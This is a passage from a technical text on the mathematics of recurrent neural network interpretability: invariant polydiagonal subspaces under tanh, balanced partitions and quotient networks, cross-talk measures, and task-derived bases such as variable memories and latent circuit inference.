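With tanh, the memories of the four-neuron network affect its oscillator, but the oscillator runs undisturbed when the memories are zero. The oscillator's subspace is still invariant but no longer independent of the memories. Two complementary subspaces are independent if each part of the state evolves the same way regardless of the other part. In a linear network, complementary invariant subspaces are always independent. In a tanh network, we have to check invariance and independence separately, because $\tanh(W(u+v))$ is generally not the sum of $\tanh(Wu)$ and $\tanh(Wv)$.

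### Which subspaces stay invariant

In *Invariant Synchrony and Anti-Synchrony Subspaces of Weighted Networks*, Nijholt, Sieben and Swift (2022) call a subspace polydiagonal if it is defined only by requiring certain coordinates to be equal, opposite or zero. The oscillator's plane, $(a,b,a,b)$, and the memories' plane, $(a,b,-a,-b)$, are both polydiagonal. The line through $(2,1,-1)$ is not, because one coordinate is twice another.

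For the update $h \mapsto \tanh(Wh)$, with $W$ invertible and no input or offset, every invariant subspace is polydiagonal. To prove it, let $V$ be invariant and take any $u = Wv$ with $v$ in $V$. For every small number $t$, the vector

$$\tanh(tu) = tu - \tfrac13 t^3u^3 + \tfrac{2}{15}t^5u^5 - \dots$$

lies in $V$, where the powers act on each coordinate separately. A subspace that contains this whole curve also contains the vector that multiplies each power of $t$. All the odd coefficients of tanh are nonzero, so $V$ contains $u, u^3, u^5$ and so on. In particular $V$ contains $WV$, and since $W$ is invertible the two have the same dimension and are equal. So $W$ maps $V$ onto itself, and $V$ contains every odd power of each of its vectors.

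Odd powers pull apart coordinates of different magnitude. From $u = (2,1,-1)$ we get $u^3 = (8,1,-1)$, and therefore

$$u^3 - u = (6,0,0), \qquad 4u - u^3 = (0,3,-3).$$

Any invariant subspace that contains $(2,1,-1)$ must therefore contain $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,-1)$. In general, suppose the nonzero coordinates of $u$ have $r$ different magnitudes $m_1, \dots, m_r$. Let $s_g$ have the signs of $u$ on the coordinates of magnitude $m_g$ and zeros elsewhere. Then $u^{2k+1} = \sum_g m_g^{2k+1}s_g$, and we can solve for every $s_g$ using the first $r$ odd powers.

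We choose $u$ in $V$ so that two of its coordinates are equal or opposite, or one is zero, only if the same is true for every vector in $V$. Almost every vector in $V$ meets this condition, because the exceptions fill finitely many smaller subspaces. Every vector in $V$ is then a combination of the $s_g$, so $V$ is polydiagonal.

Conversely, tanh keeps equal coordinates equal, opposite coordinates opposite and zero coordinates zero, so every polydiagonal subspace that is invariant under $W$ is also invariant under the tanh update. If $W$ is not invertible, every subspace of its kernel is invariant too, even if it is not polydiagonal, because the network sends every state in the kernel to zero.

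This makes invariance much more informative than in the linear case. Nijholt and colleagues count 116 polydiagonal subspaces in four dimensions, and the number is finite in any dimension. Apart from the zero subspace and the whole space, each is invariant only if the weights satisfy certain exact equations. With tanh, a random Gaussian matrix therefore has no invariant subspaces other than those two, although it almost always splits as a linear map. The four-neuron matrix has eight invariant subspaces, including those two, and all eight are polydiagonal.

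The result of Nijholt and colleagues concerns networks in continuous time,

$$\dot x_i = f(x_i) + \sum_j M_{ij}x_j ,$$

and asks which subspaces are invariant for a whole class of functions $f$. If $f$ can be any odd function, they are exactly the polydiagonal subspaces that $M$ maps into themselves. If $f$ only has to satisfy $f(0)=0$, conditions of the form $x_i = -x_j$ with nonzero coordinates drop out. If $f$ can be any smooth function, only equalities remain. The discrete-time argument needs only one function, because tanh supplies every odd power by itself.

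It is quick to check whether a module's subspace is polydiagonal. Let $X$ be a matrix whose columns form a basis of the subspace, so that each neuron has one row. Group the nonzero rows so that two rows are together when they are equal or opposite. The subspace is polydiagonal exactly when there are as many groups as columns. For the oscillator, the rows are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. These form two groups, and $X$ has two columns, so the subspace is polydiagonal.

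Listing all invariant polydiagonal subspaces is harder. Neuberger, Sieben and Swift (2024), in *Invariant Polydiagonal Subspaces of Matrices and Constraint Programming*, note that the problem is NP-complete even for subspaces defined by equalities alone. Their method gives each coordinate an integer label, with opposite labels for opposite coordinates, and passes the conditions to a constraint solver. For a ring of 50 nodes, it found all 250 invariant polydiagonal subspaces in about two minutes. The method needs integer or rational weights and exact equalities, so it would find nothing in a typical trained network unless the weights were first rounded to a coarse grid.

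### Balanced groups of neurons

Synchronisation researchers have long used the case with equalities only. A partition of a network's nodes is equitable, or balanced, if all the nodes in a group receive the same total weight from each group, even if their individual weights differ. Neuberger, Sieben and Swift (2019), in *Invariant Synchrony Subspaces of Sets of Matrices*, describe such partitions as invariant subspaces of the network's matrix. In the four-neuron network, neurons 1 and 3 each receive a total weight of 0 from {1, 3} and 0.8 from {2, 4}. Neurons 2 and 4 each receive −0.8 from {1, 3} and 0 from {2, 4}.

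To write this as an equation, let $H$ have one row per neuron and one column per group, with a 1 where the neuron belongs to the group. The partition is balanced exactly when $WH = HB$ for some smaller matrix $B$. If every neuron's activity equals that of its group, then $h = Hy$ and

$$\tanh(WHy) = \tanh(HBy) = H\tanh(By).$$

The groups therefore follow $y \mapsto \tanh(By)$, a tanh network called the quotient network. The calculation also works for opposite coordinates, where $H$ has an entry of −1, because tanh is odd. *A Bifurcation Lemma for Invariant Subspaces* (2023) shows that, in continuous time, the dynamics on an invariant polydiagonal subspace are those of a smaller network, including when some coordinates are opposite. For the oscillator and the memories, the quotient matrices are the two blocks found earlier by hand.

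Whether two cells can stay equal also depends on the form of the coupling function. *Synchrony and Anti-Synchrony in Weighted Networks* (Aguiar and Dias, 2020) gives an example in which cell 1 receives input from cell 2 with weight 1, and cell 2 receives input from cell 1 with weight 2. Under a general coupling function, the two cells cannot stay equal because their inputs differ. They can stay equal if the coupling is zero whenever their states are equal, for example when it is proportional to the difference between them.

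A recent result applies quotient networks to a threshold model. Boudourides (2026), in *Collective Hysteresis and Multistability in Threshold Networks*, studies

$$\dot x = -x + F(\alpha u + \beta Wx),$$

where $F$ acts on each node separately, $u$ is an external stimulus, and the weights are nonnegative and add up to 1 in each row. For every equitable partition, the groups follow the same equation with the smaller matrix $B$ in place of $W$. In a 15-node network with groups of 4, 5 and 6 nodes, trajectories of the full network that start in the subspace match those of the three-variable quotient to within $4\times10^{-11}$. Boudourides points out that the groups need not be communities with dense internal connections, which is the structure that graph clustering looks for.

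If the groups in this model do not interact and each can be either active or quiet, $m$ groups have $2^m$ stable combinations. Boudourides proves that all of them survive if the coupling between groups is weak enough. How weak it must be depends on the feedback. For two groups in his main numerical example, with $\beta = 4$, the stable states with one active and one quiet group disappear once each group takes more than about 3.7% of its feedback from the other. A small coupling can therefore remove a function that depends on two groups holding different values.

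An exact quotient also does not guarantee that the full network stays near the subspace. Bertè, Njougouo and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional preservation of chimera states under equitable network coarse-graining*, simulated a ring of 500 coupled oscillators in which synchronised and unsynchronised regions can coexist. Even when the ring started exactly in the subspace, rounding errors could grow until it left. They measure stability with the transverse Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small deviations from the subspace grow or shrink. A positive value means that the subspace is invariant but unstable. In the four-neuron network, every deviation shrinks by at least 20% per step, because $W$ shrinks every vector to at most 0.8 of its length and tanh has slope at most 1.

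### The oscillator and the memories together

To see how strong the interaction is, drop the factors of $\sqrt2$ from the previous section's coordinates, so that neurons 1 and 3 receive $p+q$ and $p-q$ from the oscillator and the slow memory. The oscillator's new value is the average of their activities:

$$\frac{\tanh(p+q)+\tanh(p-q)}{2} = \frac{\sinh 2p}{\cosh 2p + \cosh 2q} \approx p - \frac{p^3}{3} - pq^2 .$$

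The memory's new value is half the difference of the two activities, which is the same fraction with $\sinh 2q$ on top. For $p = 0.5$:

| $q$ | Oscillator after tanh | Reduction caused by memory | Memory after tanh | Reduction caused by oscillator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.462 | – | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.459 | 1% | 0.079 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.381 | 18% | 0.381 | 18% |
| 1 | 0.222 | 52% | 0.684 | 10% |
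| 2 | 0.041 | 91% | 0.946 | 2% |

The larger signal suppresses the smaller one by pushing both neurons into the flat part of tanh, but it never reverses the smaller signal's sign. The approximation with $pq^2$ is accurate only for small values. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, it gives −0.04 instead of 0.22. Without input, the memory's contribution cannot exceed 0.8 once the neurons' activities lie between −1 and 1, so the larger values in the table require an input. Even without input, the memory can reduce a weak oscillation by up to 44% in a single step.

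The two memories do not interact while the oscillator is silent, because the slow one uses neurons 1 and 3 and the fast one uses neurons 2 and 4. The oscillator connects the two pairs. A strong fast memory weakens the oscillator on neurons 2 and 4, and at the next step the weaker oscillator suppresses the slow memory less.

With ReLU, the memories' subspace is no longer invariant. Multiplying the slow memory's state $(1,0,-1,0)$ by $W$ gives $(0.8,0,-0.8,0)$, and ReLU changes this to $(0.8,0,0,0)$, which is half in the oscillator's subspace and half in the memories'. From then on only neuron 1 is active, and its activity falls to 40% of its previous value at each step.

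A subspace can remain invariant under ReLU even when the mechanism that led a researcher to it is lost. The oscillator's subspace remains invariant because equal inputs still give equal activities, but the oscillation stops. Multiplying $(1,0,1,0)$ by $W$ gives $(0,-0.8,0,-0.8)$, which ReLU sets to zero.

### Independence at every level of saturation

Let $K$ be a subspace that contains everything outside some module. The module is free of outside influence if changing the present state along $K$ changes the next state only along $K$. This holds exactly when the Jacobian at every state maps $K$ into itself. Differentiating shows that the Jacobian condition is necessary, and integrating along a line of states shows that it is sufficient.

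Chemists use an equivalent test to find combinations of concentrations that obey their own equations. *Symbolic lumping of some catenary, mamillary and circular compartmental systems* (2008) notes that linear systems always have such combinations, while nonlinear systems may have none. According to *CLUE* (2020), it is enough to test finitely many constant matrices when the system is polynomial. *Exact linear reduction for rational dynamical systems* (2022) shows that any set of matrices that spans all the Jacobians is sufficient for the test.

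In a tanh network the Jacobian is $DW$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of tanh slopes. Suppose that $W$ is invertible and that $DW$ maps a subspace $K$ into itself for every positive diagonal $D$. Then $K$ consists of all states that are zero outside some fixed set of neurons.

1. With $D = I$, the matrix $W$ maps $K$ into itself. Since $W$ is invertible, every $k$ in $K$ equals $Wk'$ for some $k'$ in $K$.
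2. For every positive $D$, the vector $Dk = DWk'$ therefore lies in $K$.
3. Let $D$ double coordinate $i$ and leave the others alone. Then $Dk - k$ lies in $K$, and its only possible nonzero entry is $k_i$, in position $i$. If any vector in $K$ uses neuron $i$, then $K$ contains the state in which only neuron $i$ is active.

A split that holds at every level of saturation must therefore divide the neurons themselves into groups. Since $W$ must also map $K$ into itself, the neurons in $K$ have zero weights to all the others. Albertini and Sontag use subspaces of this kind to simplify networks. If no chain of nonzero weights leads from a set of neurons to the output, deleting those neurons doesn't change the outputs. A dense invertible matrix has no such set, so a dense tanh network contains no module, however well its matrix splits. The argument also covers ReLU, whose slopes are 0 or 1.

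Exact independence fails even when activity is arbitrarily weak, although the dependence is then tiny. Because $W$ is invertible, there are arbitrarily small states in which only neuron $i$ receives input. In such a state, neuron $i$ has a slope slightly below 1 and every other neuron has a slope of exactly 1, so the difference between the Jacobian there and the one at zero isolates neuron $i$, as in the proof.

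The restriction comes from applying the nonlinearity to each neuron separately. Other nonlinear systems can contain an independent part that is spread over several variables. Demin, Demitraki and Pogudin (2023), in *Exact hierarchical reductions of dynamical models via linear transformations*, give the example of an enzyme that can be free ($E$), bound to another molecule ($ES$) or inactive ($E^*$). The equations contain products of concentrations, yet

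$$y = [E] + [ES] - \frac{k_6}{k_5}[E^*] \quad\text{satisfies}\quad y' = -(k_5+k_6)\,y ,$$

where $k_5$ and $k_6$ are the rates of inactivation and reactivation. The products cancel, because whatever binding removes from the free enzyme it adds to the bound one. In a tanh network with an invertible matrix, nothing can cancel in this way.

The slopes also explain how the oscillator can be invariant without being independent. *Latent resonances in oscillator networks* (2026) notes that multiplying each node by its own factor preserves the subspace of a balanced partition if the factors are equal within each group. Neurons 1 and 3 receive the same input when the four-neuron oscillator is active alone, and opposite inputs when the memory is active alone. Their slopes are equal in both cases, since tanh is equally steep at $z$ and $-z$, and differ only when the oscillator and the memory are active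 together.

### Where an approximate split is still useful

If activity is weak, the modules of $W$ are almost independent. Let $P$ be the projector onto one module, let $z_2$ be what the other modules add to the neurons' inputs before tanh, and let $s$ be the largest absolute input to any neuron, with or without $z_2$. Since the slope of tanh differs from 1 by at most $s^2$, the other modules change the first one's next value by at most

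$$\|P\|\,s^2\,\|z_2\| .$$

If the modules are perpendicular and all inputs are below 0.1, the disturbance is at most 1% of the other modules' contribution. For a typical mode of a random 100-neuron matrix, $\|P\|$ is almost 7, which raises the bound to nearly 7%.

A network can also work close to a fixed point at which some neurons are strongly active, and the relevant matrix is then the Jacobian at that point, not $W$. *Random matrix theory of sparse neuronal networks with heterogeneous timescales* (2025) analyses brain-like networks this way, scaling the weights by each neuron's gain at the fixed point. Suppose a constant input saturates neuron 3 in the four-neuron network, and other constant inputs cancel its effect on the other three neurons. The Jacobian is then $W$ with its third row set to zero. The fast memory is still a module with eigenvalue 0.2, because neurons 2 and 4 keep equal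 gains. The slow memory is gone, and the oscillator now turns by about 69 degrees per step instead of 90 and shrinks to 0.57 of its length instead of 0.8. Splitting $W$ itself would therefore give the wrong modules for this regime. If the network moves between several fixed points, a description that covers all of them has to use blocks that their Jacobians share.

A task can also keep modules separate by limiting the states they take. In the formula for the oscillator, the memory enters only through $\cosh 2q$, which is the same for $q$ and $-q$. If the memory stores one bit as the sign of $q$ and keeps $|q|$ fixed, the oscillator is weaker than it would be without the memory but behaves the same for both values of the bit.

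In large networks, too, modules can interact mainly by changing each other's gain. *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks* (2020) derives equations for a few collective variables in networks whose weights come from a small number of random patterns. In any given state, the variables appear to interact linearly, but the interaction strengths depend on the neurons' average gain, which in turn depends on the variables.

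### Measuring cross-talk

The swap experiment, which could not reveal any interaction in a linear network, becomes a real test with tanh. Take two states $h$ and $h'$ that occur during the task. Build a hybrid that has module 1 from $h$ and everything else from $h'$, and apply one step of the network, $F$, with the same input. A natural score is

$$\chi = \frac{\text{average of } \|P_1[F(P_1h + P_2h') - F(h)]\|^2}{\text{average of } \|P_1[F(h') - F(h)]\|^2},$$

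where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the projectors onto module 1 and the rest. The denominator measures how much module 1 normally differs between states, so a score of 0 means no detectable influence. Suppose that in the four-neuron network $p$ is 0.5 or −0.5 and $q$ is 0 or 0.75, that all four combinations are equally likely, and that the other coordinates are zero. The score for the oscillator is then about 4%. If $q$ is 0.75 or −0.75 instead, the score is exactly 0.

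*On Data-Driven Computation of Information Transfer for Causal Inference in Dynamical Systems* (2018) similarly defines influence by comparing a system with a version in which one subspace is frozen. Both approaches can create states that never occur in the task, especially if the modules' contents are correlated. It therefore helps to check how far the hybrids lie from real states, and to follow them for as many steps as the task lasts, because small disturbances can add up.

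The Jacobian gives a more local measure. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* (2026) measures how strongly a network's positions depend on themselves by averaging, over rows, the share of each row's total that lies on the diagonal. We can apply this score to modules by rewriting the Jacobian in the module basis and replacing each block with its norm. A score of 1 means that no small change in one module affects another. For neurons 1 and 3 at $p = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, the oscillator's new value changes at a rate of 0.48 with $p$ and −0.30 with $q$, which gives a score of 0.61.

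This score can be misleading when $p$ or $q$ is zero. It always equals 1 in those states, even though a memory of $q = 1$ reduces the gain of a weak oscillation to 0.42, so the test needs states in which both modules are active. Averaging the Jacobians before computing the norms is also a mistake, because the rate of −0.30 becomes +0.30 when $q$ changes sign, and the two values cancel in the average.

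A third approach needs only recordings. *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) proposes measuring how much adding the full state improves predictions of a collective variable from its own past. But with the usual linear predictors, this would miss the interaction in the four-neuron network. If $q$ is equally likely to be positive or negative and is unrelated to $p$, the oscillator's next value has no linear dependence on $q$. A predictor that includes the product $pq^2$ would detect the interaction.

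Any cross-talk score needs a baseline, because cross-talk is small in any network whose neurons stay near zero, including an untrained one. A low score is evidence of learned separation only if other groupings of the same network's modes score clearly higher on the same states.

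## Bases built from inputs, outputs and the task

Eigenvectors depend only on $W$, so they describe how activity evolves but not what it represents. A researcher who knows the task can instead choose directions by what they store or what the readout uses, then rewrite $W$ in terms of those directions. If the chosen directions are the columns of a matrix $\Psi$, the rewritten matrix is $\Psi^{+}W\Psi$. The pseudo-inverse $\Psi^{+}$ is the ordinary inverse when $\Psi$ has one. Otherwise, it gives the coordinates of the combination of columns closest to a given state. The aim is a matrix whose entries have a meaning, such as "copy this stored number to that place", and it need not be block-diagonal.

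### Variable memories

In *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) trained tanh networks on tasks with two phases. At each of the first $s$ steps, the network receives a vector of $d$ numbers, each 1 or −1. The input then stops, and the network has to continue the sequence, using a fixed linear rule to compute each new vector from the previous $s$. In the simplest task, repeat copy, it keeps repeating the $s$ input vectors.

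They predicted that the hidden state would contain $s$ groups of $d$ directions, one group for each of the last $s$ vectors, and called these groups variable memories. At each step, the contents of variable $k$ move to variable $k-1$, and variable $s$ receives the next vector of the sequence, which the readout passes on. For $s = 3$ the predicted matrix is

$$\Phi = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & I \\ F_1 & F_2 & F_3 \end{pmatrix},$$

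where $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity and the blocks $F_k$ contain the rule. For repeat copy, $F_1 = I$ and the other two are zero, so the vectors circulate in a ring. Dimensions that the rule never uses can drop out.

The variables are not modules, because each passes its contents to the next. But in repeat copy the $d$ numbers in a vector never mix, so there are $d$ separate rings. Every ring has the same eigenvalues, $s$ evenly spaced points on the unit circle, so each eigenvalue appears $d$ times in the full matrix and cannot be used to tell the rings apart. The rings can be identified from the readout, because each of its outputs reads one ring.

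### Eigenvalues around the unit circle

Karuvally and colleagues compared the angles of the learned eigenvalues with those of $\Phi$ on four tasks with $s = d = 8$, using 20 random starts for each setting. They ignored the magnitudes because tanh keeps activity bounded even when a magnitude exceeds 1. The average error was between 0.0005 and 0.0112, presumably in radians. For comparison, neighbouring groups of eigenvalues in repeat copy are 0.79 radians apart.

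These averages leave out every setting where the learned matrix and $\Phi$ had different ranks. For repeat copy, the ranks matched in only one of six settings, the one with 128 neurons and no weight penalty. With 64 neurons, the network had exactly as many dimensions as the theory requires, but it learned a lower-rank solution that reached 97% accuracy.

A match in eigenvalues is also good evidence that the trained tanh networks work much like linear ones, but it does not favour variable memories over another linear description. After the input phase, the correct outputs of repeat copy can be any sequence with period $s$, and $\Phi$ moves one step along such a sequence. Any linear network that solves the task must therefore have the eigenvalues of $\Phi$. In the workshop version, *Episodic Memory Theory of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karuvally, Delmastro and Siegelmann (2023) say that the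 decomposition is "not unique" and that a continuum of interpretations shares the same eigenvalues.

Agreement between networks trained from different random starts may reflect the training method as much as the task. According to *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025), training can favour simple solutions so strongly that different networks end up with effectively the same minimal one.

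### Building the basis

The construction starts from the readout matrix $C$ and applies powers of $W$:

$$\Psi_s = C^{+}, \qquad \Psi_k = W^{s-k}\,\Psi_s \quad (k < s).$$

Karuvally and colleagues reason that a vector stored in variable $s$ moves one place at each step, so applying $W$ repeatedly to the directions of variable $s$ should give the directions of the other variables. They then remove any component along eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are below 1 in magnitude, because activity along them fades. They complete the basis with principal components of the remaining activity. The workshop version averaged this basis with one built forward from the input weights. The later paper leaves the form of the input weights open, because they must both write each vector into variable $s$ and suppress the rule until all the vectors have arrived, and these requirements conflict.

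In the new basis, the weights of networks trained on repeat copy show the predicted ring, but much of this pattern comes from how the basis is constructed. The equation $W\Psi_k = \Psi_{k-1}$ holds by definition for any matrix, trained or random, so the copying entries appear automatically before the clean-up. Only the return from variable 1 to variable $s$ can fail, and it succeeds whenever $W^s\Psi_s = \Psi_s$. If the persistent eigenvalues are exactly those of $\Phi$, with a full set of eigenvectors, this condition holds for any starting directions in the persistent part of the state, even those unrelated to the readout.

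The printed algorithm uses powers of $W^T$ instead. For repeat copy, these give the same directions if $W$ acts on the memories as an orthogonal matrix, so using them means the pattern also tests whether $W$ acts this way.

The hidden states are a better test, because the right numbers have to appear in the right places. Karuvally and colleagues fed the digits 3141, coded as binary vectors, into a network that stored 16 vectors of 5 numbers. The neurons' activity showed no recognisable pattern, but in the variable basis the digits appeared one after another and then shifted by one variable per step.

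### Networks that stayed unreadable

Another network was trained on the same 16 vectors of 5 numbers, but its hidden state remained unintelligible even in the new basis. Its eigenvalues formed the expected 16 groups, but each group had three or four instead of five. The network had 63 persistent directions for 80 bits. Its weights still showed variables passing their contents along, although some variables also interacted with the rest of the state. Karuvally and colleagues suggest that the network learned a nonlinear code, which is possible because it only had to store signs, not arbitrary numbers.

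In other cases the eigenvalues matched the theory but the basis still revealed nothing. Karuvally and colleagues attribute this to the pseudo-inverse, which can turn minor errors in the basis into large errors in the coordinates. As with nearly parallel eigenvectors, the risk is greatest when the columns of $\Psi$ are close to linearly dependent. Powers of $W$ can make them so, because over 15 steps a direction with an eigenvalue of 1.1 grows about fourfold relative to one with an eigenvalue of 1. The basis can also start from the wrong vectors, since the columns of $C^{+}$ are the shortest states that produce each output, and they match variable $s$ only if $s$ is perpendicular to everything the readout ignores.

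Karuvally, Sejnowski and Siegelmann (2024), in *Hidden Traveling Waves bind Working Memory Variables in Recurrent Neural Networks*, give another explanation. The rule acts from the first step, before all the vectors have arrived. From the last column of $\Phi$,

$$W\Psi_s = \Psi_{s-1} + \Psi_s F_s ,$$

so a single application of $W$ gives variable $s-1$ only if $F_s = 0$. In repeat copy the rule uses only variable 1, which stays empty until the end of the input phase, and the problem does not arise. If the rule adds up all the stored vectors, each power of $W$ mixes several variables.

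The 2024 paper describes the same circuit as a set of waves. Each of the $d$ numbers travels along a row of $s$ positions, and the rule creates new activity at the start of the row. *Traveling Waves Encode the Recent Past and Enhance Sequence Learning* (2023) had already likened a wave-carrying hidden state to a register or stack that receives inputs in sequence. Karuvally and colleagues also extended the experiments to networks with offsets, replacing $W$ with the Jacobian at a fixed point, and found similarly small errors in the angles.

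Whether anything travels depends on the basis. Take two unconnected linear neurons, one that keeps its value and one that reverses its sign at every step, and let the output be their sum:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Psi_2 \propto (1,1), \qquad \Psi_1 = W\Psi_2 \propto (1,-1).$$

In the variable basis, $W$ swaps the two coordinates, which is a perfect repeat-copy circuit for two numbers. In the neurons' own basis, $W$ passes nothing between neurons, so each neuron is an independent module. Both descriptions are exact. The variable basis explains how the network does the task but hides the division into independent modules.

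### One matrix for each character

The input-switched affine networks of Foerster and colleagues, which appeared earlier as bracket counters, can also model text. Each character $x$ has its own matrix and offset:

$$h_t = W_{x_t}h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

Their best model of Wikipedia text has 216 hidden units and 27 such maps, one for each letter and one for the space. It scored 1.58 bits per character (lower is better), compared with 1.59 for an LSTM with the same limit on parameters and 3.1 for a linear network without switching. On a larger and more varied corpus, an LSTM did clearly better, scoring 1.1 against the switching model's 1.36.

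As in other linear networks, any change of basis is exact here, provided the same $A$ applies to every character. The only nonlinear step, which turns the 27 output scores into probabilities, comes after the readout, where $A$ has already cancelled.

Foerster and colleagues chose the basis using the readout matrix $C$. Its 27 rows span a 27-dimensional readout subspace, and the remaining 189 dimensions form the orthogonal complement, which they call the computational subspace. Activity in the computational subspace has no effect on the current prediction but can affect later ones. The change of basis is a rotation, so it does not magnify errors.

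The two parts contain different information about the characters. The length of $b_x$ is strongly correlated with how common the character is, and this correlation comes almost entirely from the complement. The similarities among vowels and among consonants come from the readout subspace. The division is slightly arbitrary. Adding the same amount to all 27 scores leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one direction in the readout subspace, like the complement, has no effect on the current prediction.

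Linearity also allows an exact account of each prediction that needs no special basis. The scores at step $t$ are a constant plus one term for each earlier character, and the term for step $k$ is

$$C\,W_{x_t}W_{x_{t-1}}\cdots W_{x_{k+1}}\,b_{x_k}.$$

After "annual reve", the prediction based on the last four letters alone would be r, as in "reverse", but the contribution of "annual" changes it to n, as in "revenue".

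In the bracket counter, Foerster and colleagues used linear regression to find coordinates in which each count appears as a single 1 among zeros. In this basis, the blocks that would carry the readout part forward are nearly zero. The computational part keeps the current counts and copies them into the readout part one step late, so it affects the readout part but is not affected by it. The regression could have failed, because up to 156 combinations of previous and current counts can occur and the state has only 35 dimensions. If there were fewer combinations than dimensions, a regression could produce almost any pattern.

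### Fitting a small circuit inside a large network

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, Langdon and Engel (2025) find the basis from activity alone, without looking at the weights. They assume that the activity $h$ of $N$ neurons follows a much smaller circuit with $n$ nodes:

$$h = Qz, \qquad \dot z = -z + \text{ReLU}(wz + vx).$$

Here $\dot z$ is the rate of change of the node activities $z$, $x$ is the input, and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length one. The fit adjusts $Q$, $w$, $v$ and a readout so that the small circuit reproduces the neurons' activity and performs the task.

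Suppose the large network obeys $\dot h = -h + \text{ReLU}(Wh + Ux)$. If $h = Qz$ at all times, then $\dot h = Q\dot z$, and multiplying by $Q^T$ gives

$$Q^T\,\text{ReLU}(WQz + Ux) = \text{ReLU}(wz + vx).$$

Where every argument is positive, ReLU changes nothing. If this holds throughout some open region of inputs and states, the terms must match:

$$Q^TWQ = w, \qquad Q^TU = v.$$

Langdon and Engel say the equations hold only approximately in practice, because the fit is imperfect and the inputs and states of a simple task do not fill such a region.

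The method was tested on a network of 50 ReLU units that had to judge either the colour or the motion of a stimulus, depending on a cue. The latent circuit had eight nodes: two each for context, colour, motion and choice. It explained 96% of the variance in held-out activity. In the fitted circuit, each context node inhibits the sensory nodes irrelevant in that context. The matrix $Q^TWQ$, computed from the network's weights, had a correlation of 0.89 with the fitted connections.

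The more demanding test changed the weights. If $q_i$ is the $i$-th column of $Q$, adding a multiple of $q_iq_j^T$ to $W$ changes only the entry of $Q^TWQ$ for the connection from node $j$ to node $i$. Langdon and Engel used this to weaken the inhibition from the motion-context node to the colour nodes. Colour then influenced the large network's choices on motion trials. Weakening the connection from "red" to "choose right" reduced rightward choices on colour trials. Both results matched the small circuit's predictions.

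They repeated the analysis on 200 networks. Repeated fits to the same network gave nearly the same circuit, with an average correlation of 0.98, while different networks fell into three clusters. The circuits in all three clusters inhibited irrelevant stimuli, but those in two clusters treated left and right stimuli unequally.

### Objections to the latent circuit

The equation linking the two connectivities is weaker than invariance, which requires $WQ = Qw$. Any choice of $Q$ gives some matrix $Q^TWQ$. If $Q$ simply picks out neurons 1 and 2 of the four-neuron network, the result is

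$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ -0.4 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix},$$

which looks like a small circuit, although activity leaks to neurons 3 and 4 at the first step. A direct check is whether $WQ - QQ^TWQ$, the part of $WQ$ outside the subspace, is close to zero.

ReLU also makes an exact match harder. If the nodes switch on and off independently, the match can be exact at every state only if each neuron follows a single node, because a neuron's response bends at one threshold and a mixture of nodes bends at several. The method is meant for neurons that mix several variables, so it can be exact only while activity stays away from most of these thresholds. Langdon and Engel found that a ReLU circuit also fitted networks with a smoothed version of ReLU. Results may not carry over to tanh networks, however, because Tolmachev and Engel found that the activation function influences population trajectories,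 single-neuron selectivity and the arrangement of fixed points.

The brain data are more ambiguous than the simulations. In recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a similar task, the fitted subspaces contained only 11% and 7% of the variance, which is comparable to earlier estimates of task-related activity there. Irrelevant stimuli were suppressed in these subspaces. But when Langdon and Engel forced the connections between nodes to be zero, the fit found another subspace in the same recordings where there was little suppression. They could not perturb the monkeys' connections, but irrelevant stimuli were less suppressed on error trials, as their mechanism predicts.

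A latent circuit may also leave out connections that matter. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) confirmed, by clamping the activity, that the dominant low-dimensional dynamics were causally important, but found that the connections producing them were not necessarily the ones that most affected accuracy and adaptability. Langdon and Engel do not claim that the whole weight matrix is as simple as the circuit inside it.

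### What each basis takes for granted

MIPS puts the weights into Jordan form without being told what they should represent. The three methods here need more prior knowledge, and each can produce some structure whether or not the network learned it:

| Basis | Known in advance | What can appear regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Variable memories | The number of vectors to store, and that storage is linear | Variables that copy their contents to one another |
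| Readout and complement | The readout; for the bracket counter, also the form of the counts | A division into two subspaces |
| Latent circuit | The task variables, the number of nodes and their nonlinearity | A small circuit that performs the task |

To control for the last of these, Langdon and Engel shuffled the neural responses across trial conditions and fitted the model again. The new circuits still performed the task accurately, because the fitting procedure rewards accuracy, but their connections varied more than those fitted to the real responses. So the real responses constrain the circuit beyond what the task requires. However, the researcher determines the node labels, because in the main fits each input feeds one assigned node and each output reads from one assigned node.

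Similar controls would work for the other two methods. For variable memories, the construction can start from random persistent directions instead of the readout. If the weights look equally orderly, the order comes from the eigenvalues and the construction, and one would have to examine the hidden states to tell whether the readout picked out the stored vectors. For the text model, the readout subspace can be compared with random 27-dimensional subspaces. A random subspace of that size should contain about an eighth of the squared length of a typical offset, so a strong correlation in the 189-dimensional complement may partly reflect the complement's larger dimension.

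## Networks trained with explicit blocks

A designer can build blocks into a network before training instead of searching for them afterward. The network then consists of small recurrent units that do not interact, and a learned mixing matrix combines their states. Such networks often perform as well as dense ones, but this does not establish that the dense networks contain similar modules.

### ParaRNN

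Cai and colleagues built ParaRNN from $K$ units of equal size. Unit $k$ has its own hidden state $h_t^{(k)}$, and a matrix $M$ mixes the states of all the units:

$$h_t^{(k)} = \varphi\big(W^{(k)} h_{t-1}^{(k)} + U^{(k)} x_t + b^{(k)}\big), \qquad h_t = M \begin{pmatrix} h_t^{(1)} \\ \vdots \\ h_t^{(K)} \end{pmatrix}.$$

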